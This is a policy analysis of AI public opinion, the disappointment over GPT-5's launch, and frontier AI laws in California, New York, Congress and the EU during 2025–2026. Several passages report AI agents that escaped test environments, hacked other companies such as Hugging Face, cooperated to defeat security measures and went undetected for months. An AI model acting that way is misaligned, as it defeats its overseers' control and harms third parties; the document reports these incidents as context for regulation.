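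Hoes and Gilardi's article is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both present harms and catastrophe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that this doesn't show institutions can do the same, since research money and regulators' time are limited. The article also doesn't test the reverse effect, whether stories about present harms crowd out concern about catastrophe, which matters just as much for frontier safety rules.

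*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper also reports that Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. It concludes that advocates should campaign on everyday harms, and that this will create demand for broader measures against AI's risks. The message test supports campaigning on everyday harms, but it did not examine whether parents who are angry about chatbots go on to demand tests of frontier models.

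A real incident may make an AI catastrophe easier to believe in. In July and August 2026, Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, held focus groups in which conservative and liberal Americans recorded their reactions to a script as they heard it. The first round's script cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), catastrophic risks that had sounded like conjecture now seemed plausible.

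Focus groups are small, and the firm changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain all of the change. It also affected participants' views on policy less than their fear. Participants in the first round had already supported all six proposed measures, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems for risks, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch".

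### Do people who think AI is overhyped want frontier safety rules?

Leicht worried that officials who see AI as a bubble will dismiss warnings about its dangers. The German survey gives a hint of how the public combines these beliefs. The table groups people by their responses to two statements and shows the estimated share of each group who thought the EU's AI rules were not strict enough. This is close to what Wlezien calls demand for more in his thermostat model.

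| Response | AI will make everyday life easier | I fear AI will become uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 39% | 17% |
| Somewhat disagree | 33% | 14% |
| Somewhat agree | 27% | 28% |
| Strongly agree | 26% | 48% |

Fear of losing control of AI made much more difference to support for regulation than doubt about its usefulness, but people who doubted its usefulness were also more afraid. Cremaschi and colleagues estimate that 64 percent of people who strongly disagreed that AI would make life easier strongly feared it would become uncontrollable, compared with 23 percent of those who strongly agreed. Similarly, participants in the 2026 American focus groups did not believe many of the promises about health, food and the economy in a pro-technology script that Engagious also tested, but they supported the safety measures.

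This suggests that doubting AI's benefits does not usually stop people from fearing it. But people who expect no benefit from AI may think it is weak, or they may think it is powerful and bad for people like them. Only the first group thinks AI is overhyped, and neither study distinguishes between the two.

No study appears to have measured whether people who think AI is overhyped are more or less likely than others to support frontier safety rules. Some newer experiments do not address this either. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a trial that includes attitudes to AI regulation, but its videos explain how technology can replace workers or make them more productive. *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences* describes another with six kinds of information, including job losses, biased algorithms and privacy, but none about exaggerated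 claims. A survey could start by asking whether AI can do what companies claim and whether the government should test the most capable models before release. Without such a survey, the most plausible guess is that disappointment reduces support for frontier safety rules among people who conclude that AI is weak, but has little effect on support among people who conclude only that AI is not for their benefit.

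## What happened to the policy debate when GPT-5 fell short of expectations?

OpenAI released GPT-5, a new model for ChatGPT, on August 7, 2025, and many users found it underwhelming. The launch is the clearest recent case of under-delivery alone, because most complaints were that GPT-5 was less impressive than its promoters had said or less pleasant to use than the model it replaced. If disappointment by itself raises or lowers officials' interest in frontier safety rules, some sign of that should appear in the months after the launch.

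### What people expected

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had set the standard for GPT-5. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, leading researchers began to warn publicly of an existential threat soon after GPT-4's release, largely because AI seemed further along than they had realized. Many people expected GPT-5 to be as big a surprise, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, encouraged this. In January 2025 he wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Goldman 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*). Definitions of AGI vary, but most describe an AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a person. Altman also said that GPT-5's abilities scared him, and at the launch he compared using it to having an expert with a PhD in your pocket.

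The launch went badly. GPT-5 was several models behind a router, software that chooses which one answers each question, and the router did not work properly at first. OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning and set tight limits on use. People posted GPT-5's basic mistakes online, such as a mislabeled map of the United States. More than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring back an older model, GPT-4o, according to Newport's *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*. OpenAI restored it within about a week, and Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things".

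Many of these complaints were about losing older models and had little to do with how intelligent GPT-5 was. Some people missed GPT-4o's personality, and others had built their work around a model that suddenly disappeared. Altman told reporters that business demand for OpenAI's models had doubled since the release, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

### What METR measured

METR, an organization that tests AI models, pays skilled people to do software tasks, times them, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's "50 percent time horizon" is how long people take to do tasks that METR expects the model to complete half the time. The table shows METR's estimates of this horizon, as reported by Obsolete.

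| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |

Since 2019 the time horizon had doubled about every seven months. At that rate, GPT-4's five minutes would have grown to about an hour and a half by August 2025, so GPT-5 was ahead of the long-term trend. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called it "somewhat above-trend", according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, published the day after the launch. GPT-5 multiplied the time horizon by 27, compared with 33 for GPT-4, but it arrived after a shorter gap, so progress per month was slightly faster.

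These estimates are rough. When METR tested a successor to GPT-5 that November, it put the time horizon at 162 minutes but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 75 to 350. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Users could therefore have been right to be disappointed even if evaluators were right to be impressed.

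The name "GPT-5" caused some of the disappointment. Rohan Pandey, who worked on the model, told critics that each earlier version had used about 100 times as much computing power in its initial training as the one before, and that GPT-5 had not. OpenAI had aimed for a model cheap enough to offer to everyone. It had also released several stronger models since GPT-4, so people compared GPT-5 with models a few months old. Newport's less flattering explanation is that AI companies were gaining less and less from making models bigger and had turned to refining the ones they had. Both accounts can be true, and neither implies that progress had stopped.

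AI progress in 2025 was slower than the boldest forecasts, including *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75 percent. Most other forecasters underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed predictions about the 18 months to October 2026 and found that the public, AI experts and skilled forecasters had all expected less than happened.

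### What officials said

Two days after GPT-5's launch, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, posted a long statement on X, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces in full. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote, meaning predictions that AI would soon escape human control. Sacks argued that the "doomers" had expected one leading model to improve itself rapidly and leave the others behind. Instead, he said, the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and people still had to give the models goals and check their work. He called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

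Sacks's statement was more careful than its opening suggests. He referred to "the latest releases" without naming GPT-5, and he praised the strong improvement in the top models. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) noted that he also acknowledged the situation could change.

His evidence counts against the scenario in which one company pulls far ahead, but it has little bearing on the other dangers that frontier safety rules address. For example, if models can help someone attack a power grid, the public is no safer when five companies have them than when only one does.

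Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further within weeks, saying that the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong". Marcus writes in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Krishnan was also annoyed when one of the creators of *AI 2027* pushed back the scenario's dates. In 1972, Lighthill drew a similar lesson from failed predictions.

Some of the other evidence about Washington is secondhand. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, wrote that many people there who barely used AI were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed, though he did not think it had. His account is credible evidence of what people were discussing, but it does not report any decisions they made.

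The Financial Times article *Is AI hitting a wall?* (Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2025) went further, reporting that suspicions of an AI slowdown were already starting to influence American trade and technology policy. Its main examples were Sacks's statement and Trump's decision to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H20 AI chips to China. But Nvidia had announced on July 14 that the government would grant the licenses (Fortune, 2025), more than three weeks before GPT-5 came out. In August Trump settled the terms, which gave the government 15 percent of the sales. GPT-5's launch may have made the deal easier to defend, but it cannot have caused the original decision.

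### What commentators feared

*GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, makes the best-known argument that the launch harmed the case for regulation. Altman had told Congress in 2023 that releasing better models gradually would give people and institutions time to adjust. The article argues that this mostly worked, because each impressive release made officials take AI more seriously, but warns that GPT-5 "might have undone much of that work". Officials would hear that AI was slowing down, and preparing for much more powerful systems would seem less urgent. Apart from Sacks's statement, this was a prediction, and the article does not name a bill that had lost support.

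Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, called the launch a "Reverse DeepSeek Moment" in *GPT-5*. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a good but not leading model called r1, and many people concluded that China had caught up. Mowshowitz thinks the same kinds of error then worked in OpenAI's disfavor:

- People thought r1 had cost far less than it really did, and assumed that GPT-5 had cost far more.
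- DeepSeek's app made a good first impression, while GPT-5's faulty router and usage limits made a bad one.
- Many people judged GPT-5 by its fast, cheap version and overlooked the stronger ones.

The comparison is persuasive about how a single release can mislead people, but DeepSeek's model set off a huge sell-off in technology shares, whereas AI shares held up after GPT-5. GPT-5's release is therefore not a test of Leicht's prediction about how a market correction would affect safety regulation.

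Mowshowitz worried that Washington would make bad decisions, but he doubted that GPT-5 had caused the ones people blamed on it. The administration had made selling American chips and models its priority months before the launch. In his view, the launch was only "the latest talking point".

Other supporters of safety rules saw a lasting "perception gap". Models that reason at length before answering had recently made large advances in mathematics and programming, but someone who uses a chatbot to write emails would hardly notice. If officials judge AI by the products they use themselves, they may swing between alarm and complacency with every release. Proposed remedies included letting officials try demonstrations of dangerous abilities and requiring companies to warn governments when they expect a big advance. Obsolete makes a related criticism of gradual release, which is that people may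 dismiss each small step and never notice how much has changed.

Companies also had something to gain from lower expectations. By that summer, Altman was calling AGI "not a super-useful term." Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman that this was a way for OpenAI to avoid regulation while it kept building more powerful models.

### The case for stricter rules

The launch pushed at least one person toward regulation. Said Kaymakci, a consultant who had built his work around ChatGPT, described his change of mind in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* (2025). He had worried for years that too much regulation would help China, but now he wanted independent audits, whistleblower protections, and a federal AI safety board that could pause or recall dangerous systems.

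His argument holds whether or not AI is overhyped. If Altman knew that AGI was far off, he may have misled investors, and the authorities should investigate possible securities fraud. If AGI really is close, a company that cannot manage a product launch should not be trusted to build it without supervision, because nobody could bring back the old model after a catastrophe.

The second half of this argument is a rare example of a disappointing product leading to a demand for frontier safety rules. Kaymakci made that demand only because he took the possibility of AGI seriously, citing Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that it could wipe out humanity. Several of his other demands, such as notice before a company retires a model and liability for disrupted work, would help customers without reducing severe risks. He was writing as a disappointed customer, and there is no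 sign that legislators adopted his argument.

### Did any bills stall?

Frontier safety bills kept advancing after the GPT-5 launch, which suggests that the launch did not close a policy window. California's SB 53 became law at the end of September, less than eight weeks after the launch, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. In mid-August, an industry group was still urging California's governor to oppose SB 53, and OpenAI was asking him to treat its existing commitments, such as the EU's code of practice, as compliance with state law. Evidently, neither expected disappointment with GPT-5 to defeat the bill.

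The two laws are hard to reconcile with a general loss of interest, but they do not prove that the launch had no effect. Legislators had been working on both bills before August, and each might have been stronger if GPT-5 had amazed everyone.

Congress was already unlikely to pass a federal framework for AI when GPT-5 launched. That week, Transformer reported a survey in which only 22 percent of leading Washington lobbyists expected it to do so that year. They must have answered before GPT-5 could disappoint them. The Trump administration had also made its position clear long before the launch. Trump revoked President Biden's order on safety testing on his first day back in office, and Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

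Congress responded much faster that month to harm from AI in use. After Reuters revealed that an internal Meta policy allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation within days. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" rose that month. The rise coincided with news of suicides linked to chatbots, not with GPT-5's launch, so the model's disappointing performance does not seem to have made the public look for new laws.

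Disappointment with GPT-5 does not seem to have made people oppose regulation. Demand for regulation was slightly higher in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll than in its April 2025 poll. Polls so far apart could miss a brief dip, but they rule out a large and lasting fall.

### What changed when stronger models arrived

Sacks kept attacking AI safety advocates after August, but he changed his reasons. In November 2025 he blamed the public's dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). By January 2026 he was warning that pessimism could cost America the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). By September 2026 he had left his White House post and far stronger models were available. He then described the alarm about AI as a political ploy (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic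 as political ploy for major players*). He kept his conclusion even after his original evidence for it no longer held, so he probably used GPT-5 as an argument for a view he already had.

Other officials did change their minds, and any complacency GPT-5 had encouraged lasted about nine months at most. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave a few dozen companies access to Mythos, a model so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that the government considered it a national security risk. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access. By May it was considering government reviews of powerful models before release, an idea its officials had mocked, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models.

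On May 21, Trump made a last-minute decision to postpone the resulting executive order, under which companies could voluntarily submit models for testing up to 90 days before release. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all lobbied him against it, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Sacks reportedly told him voluntary testing would turn into a licensing system and slow down new models. Both objections are stronger if AI is powerful, and neither depends on AI being overhyped.

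*Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the heads of the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation in September 2026, and that Trump answered that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI. Two weeks later he announced the voluntary accord with six companies. Federal officials had resisted binding rules in 2025 because AI seemed to be slowing down, and they could use its acceleration as a reason to keep resisting them in 2026.

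GPT-5's launch seems to have changed arguments more than policy. No known frontier safety bill failed because of it, and the federal government had abandoned mandatory safety testing more than six months earlier. The launch might have discouraged someone from proposing a bill, which would not appear in a record of votes and signatures.

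## Which laws followed the turn in opinion in 2025 and 2026?

The two main American laws on frontier AI began before the public turned against AI. New York's legislature passed the first version of its RAISE Act in June 2025, and California's governor signed SB 53 that September. In Gallup's 2025 poll, fewer people said AI was harmful on balance than in 2023 or 2026. After opinion turned, states passed more laws on children, jobs and AI auditors. The federal government obtained voluntary promises from AI companies, but Congress passed no frontier safety law.

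### How California and New York regulated frontier AI

The argument for California's SB 53 was about what frontier AI models can do, and it did not depend on people's bad experiences with chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. He then asked a group of AI researchers for advice. Their June 2025 report analyzed the capabilities of frontier models and the resulting risks, and SB 53 built on it, as Newsom recounts in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

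Newsom also presented SB 53 as good for business, promising both public trust and continued innovation in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The act creates CalCompute, a public computing cluster at the University of California for startups and researchers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

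New York took longer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would adopt her changes the next year. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules under the act, so New York could tighten its requirements without another vote in the legislature.

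The final version of New York's RAISE Act is weaker than the one the legislature first passed. It doesn't require outside audits or protect whistleblowers, and its fines are lower, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Developers must still report safety incidents within 72 hours. The largest ones must also publish a plan for managing risk and follow it, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). This last duty matters because following a published plan was previously voluntary.

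Hochul negotiated these changes, which weakened the bill, between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, even though Quinnipiac was recording a sharp rise in pessimism about AI at the time.

### What Congress offered in exchange for overriding the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to preserve state laws protecting children and musicians whose voices AI can imitate. She negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for such laws, then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium from the bill.

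Fewer senators opposed preemption in principle than voted to remove the moratorium. Cruz himself voted to remove it once it was certain to fail, and he has kept working on a federal law that would override state laws.

President Trump then tried to do part of this without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court or pressure states through federal grants. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later.

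The order also called for a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws but exempt state rules on child safety and most rules on data centers. Laws like SB 53 were not exempted. Even politicians who wanted to override the states were evidently reluctant to oppose parents or people living near data centers.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, it would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates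 opposed it. One safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

By September, Senate negotiators were considering a stronger proposal. Their draft would also override state AI laws, but it would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a duty of care) and would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

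In a little over a year, supporters of preemption went from offering no frontier safety rules in return to offering audits and then a power to stop releases. Growing alarm about AI may explain this, but so may Republicans' need for votes from outside their party, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Republicans have fewer. Neither draft has become law.

### The agent incidents and the measures of September 2026

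In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had gone beyond their assigned tests and hacked other companies. The attack on Hugging Face was the best known. According to Newsom's order, agents sometimes worked together to defeat the security measures around them, and some went undetected for months. The order also mentions several apparent attempts by people to use AI products to make bioweapons.

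Politicians in both Sacramento and Washington responded within weeks.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on artificial superintelligence on September 3, after a string of AI-powered cyberattacks (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*). On September 23, they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Some current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

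*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is much easier to meet. A model that can prove famous theorems and write most of a company's software might qualify, even if it makes mistakes no competent assistant would. The definition matters because an individual who breaks the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could lose its right to exist.

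On September 9, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who check AI systems. SB 813 sets criteria for approving independent organizations that review AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from doing audits needed to comply with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was inventing its own standards while national and international ones were still being developed. OpenAI supported both bills.

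Nine days later Newsom issued an executive order to speed up this work. He asked state agencies whether California could make large frontier developers host auditors in their laboratories, and whether it could require a "kill switch" for frontier models. The September laws probably regulated auditors without requiring developers to hire any, since the state was still considering whether to make audits compulsory. The order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

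Newsom's administration published its recommendations in an 85-page report in November. Newsom said on December 1 that four legislators had since drafted bills based on it. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) describes related proposals to control the pace of AI development and require safety evaluations. Newsom planned another order to prepare agencies for these laws before the legislature passed them. He leaves office in January, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put independent verification and "real shutdown authority" into law.

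On September 29 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating a federal AI Safety Board. Developers would have to let the board examine a new frontier model at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Warner asked for unanimous consent, which skips debate but fails if a single senator objects, and Cruz objected. He said that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power and that federal standards also had to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

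This revealed little about how many senators want mandatory tests, because they did not vote on that question. Cruz said he was working with colleagues in both parties on his own bill about catastrophic risk. In a newspaper article published the same day, Senator Josh Hawley, another Republican, called for mandatory testing before release.

**The White House accord.** Warner made his attempt while the heads of several AI companies were having lunch with Trump. They signed an accord that committed their companies to audits, internal controls and working to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding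 people." The accord leaves open the possibility of turning the promises into law later.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House announced some on December 3, after its AI task force had met the six signatories. By December 31, each company is to form a team that monitors model safety, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

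The accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. Each company also picks its own auditor, which may hesitate to embarrass a client it wants to keep. The accord is voluntary but might have some legal effect, because state attorneys general can argue that a company deceived its customers if it publicly promised an audit and then skipped it.

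### Children, workers and data centers

Politicians found it easier to pass laws against harm from AI already in use. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Only two members of the House voted against it.

That October California passed SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to a machine. Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote the bill, cited a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot. People injured by a violation can sue the company. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill at the same time because he thought it might effectively ban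 chatbots for minors. He signed 13 more bills to protect children from technology on September 10, 2026, a day after he signed the auditing laws.

State attorneys general sued OpenAI without waiting for new laws. Florida sued in June 2026, and the larger group of states followed in October. The suits are still in court and could end in damages or a settlement that changes OpenAI's conduct. Because the October complaints cover rogue agents as well as harm to users, a court might have to decide whether promises about frontier safety misled the public.

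Workers got new protection in California too. On September 30, 2026, Newsom signed laws that forbid employers to rely only on AI when they fire or discipline someone and require them to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The state labor federation had campaigned for the laws, but they don't stop companies from replacing staff with AI.

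The same day, Newsom signed a less noticed bill that bears directly on severe risks. It requires companies that make synthetic genes to verify their customers' identities and check the genetic sequences they order. A person who gets a recipe for a virus from an AI model still needs someone to make the genetic material, so the law could prevent an attack without regulating any model.

Data centers have produced many proposals and a wide range of remedies:

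- Texas passed SB 6 in June 2025. It applies to data centers and other new customers that would use at least 75 megawatts. They must pay for studies of their connection to the grid, and the grid operator can have their power cut in an emergency.
- In New York, legislators introduced a bill in February 2026 for a moratorium of about three years on permits for new data centers.
- In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro proposed the same month that developers who want the state's help should supply their own electricity or pay for what they need.

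The Texas law was meant to protect other customers from blackouts and higher costs while letting the industry grow, so it sets conditions on data centers more than it limits them. A moratorium on permits, like the one proposed in New York, would limit the industry's growth. Sanders was the first member of Congress to call for a national moratorium on building data centers. Trump wants rapid construction, and said in September that technology companies would make communities "happy" about it.

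### Europe postponed some rules and added a ban

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, with duties that start in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, to simplify the Act. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and it wanted to reduce the burden on European business. The amendment came into force on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

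It postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets public benefits. Those duties were to begin in August 2026 but now start on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. People wrongly accused of fraud by a benefits agency, as in the Dutch childcare scandal, will therefore wait longer for protection.

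The same amendment bans "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude ones, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. Around New Year 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok had flooded the social network X with sexualized pictures of women and children, and the European Parliament pressed for a ban while considering the Omnibus. As with the GM directive in the 1990s, officials began a revision to help industry and lawmakers made part of it stricter after a scandal, but this time the revision also kept its original purpose.

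The Omnibus left the Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models in place. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). These powers had been scheduled since 2024, so they were not a response to the summer's incidents, but those incidents may be their first serious test. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that agents got out of test environments. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research, which could put a laboratory's internal tests outside the Commission's powers.

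### Which grievances produced binding rules?

The table lists the main measures by date and classifies each by its sponsors' stated reasons, which may differ from their actual motives.

| Measure | Target | Grievance its sponsors cited | Fate by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, May 2025 | Sexual deepfakes and websites that host them | Harm in use | Law |
| Texas SB 6, June 2025 | Data centers and other very large power users | Costs to bystanders | Law |
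| Senate vote on preemption, July 2025 | Moratorium on state AI laws | Harm in use, mainly to children and artists | Senate removed the moratorium, 99–1 |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | Frontier developers | Alarm at capability | Law, in force since January 2026 |
| California SB 243, October 2025 | Companion chatbots | Harm in use | Law, in force since January 2026 |
| Trump's order on state laws, December 2025 | State AI laws | None of the four; burden on companies | Binds federal agencies; repeals no state law |
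| New York RAISE Act, December 2025, final version March 2026 | Frontier developers | Alarm at capability | Law, takes effect January 2027 |
| House and Senate drafts, June and September 2026 | State AI laws and frontier developers | Conflicting state rules; alarm at capability | Not law |
| Digital Omnibus delay, July 2026 | High-risk AI systems in the EU | None of the four; burden on companies | Law; duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
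| Digital Omnibus ban, July 2026 | Nudification apps in the EU | Harm in use | Law; applies since December 2, 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, September 2026 | AI auditors | Partly alarm at capability | Law; registry due by 2029 |
| California child-protection laws, September 2026 | Technology that children use | Harm in use | Law |
| Newsom's order N-9-26, September 2026 | State agencies | Alarm at capability | Agencies reported in November; legislators are drafting bills |
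| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Frontier developers | Alarm at capability | Not law |
| Warner's AI Safety Board bill, September 2026 | Frontier developers | Alarm at capability | One senator blocked it |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six AI companies | Alarm at capability | Voluntary; first deadlines on December 31 |
| California workplace laws, September 2026 | Employers | Costs to bystanders | Law |
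| State suits against OpenAI, June and October 2026 | OpenAI | Harm in use, alarm at capability, false promises of safety | In court |

Nine entries created new binding rules. Sponsors cited harm from AI already in use for four of them, alarm at AI's capabilities for three, and costs to bystanders for two. None was a response to products that did too little. Only the lawsuits involved products that fell short of what was promised, and those promises were about safety. The White House accord, the only set of voluntary promises, was a response to alarm at AI's capabilities.

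These numbers are crude because one entry covers 13 laws, the table leaves out hundreds of smaller state bills, and a different choice of measures would change the totals. The absence of laws against under-delivery is more reliable, since such a law would have been unusual enough to attract attention, and false advertising is already illegal.

Laws on harms from deployed AI and laws on frontier AI differ more in what they require than in number. Legislators responded to harms from deployed AI partly with bans, such as the US ban on publishing sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent and the EU ban on nudification apps. American laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to publish plans, follow them and report incidents. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives an official the power to stop the release of a dangerous model, although the European Commission has something close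 to that power.

One reason may be that legislators could ban nudification apps without giving up anything they valued, whereas banning powerful general-purpose models would mean losing medical research, tax revenue and possibly a lead over China. Frontier AI companies also have more to lose than the makers of nudification apps, and more money to spend on resisting a ban.

### Did disappointment or alarm prompt the frontier measures?

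Sponsors of the frontier measures almost always argued that AI was dangerous because it was powerful, and none argued that frontier models needed testing because chatbots had disappointed people. Sanders said that companies were losing control of their technology. Newsom's order cites hacking agents and attempted bioweapons, and says that these revelations led many Americans, including company leaders, to ask for slower development and stricter rules.

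But sponsors choose reasons that will persuade. Earlier in 2026, Casar had urged Democrats to be "AI populists" on behalf of working people who expected AI to make them poorer. In June, Sanders had proposed a public wealth fund paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Both men opposed the industry over jobs and inequality before the agent incidents became public. The incidents may have changed their minds about superintelligence, or given them a better argument against companies they already distrusted.

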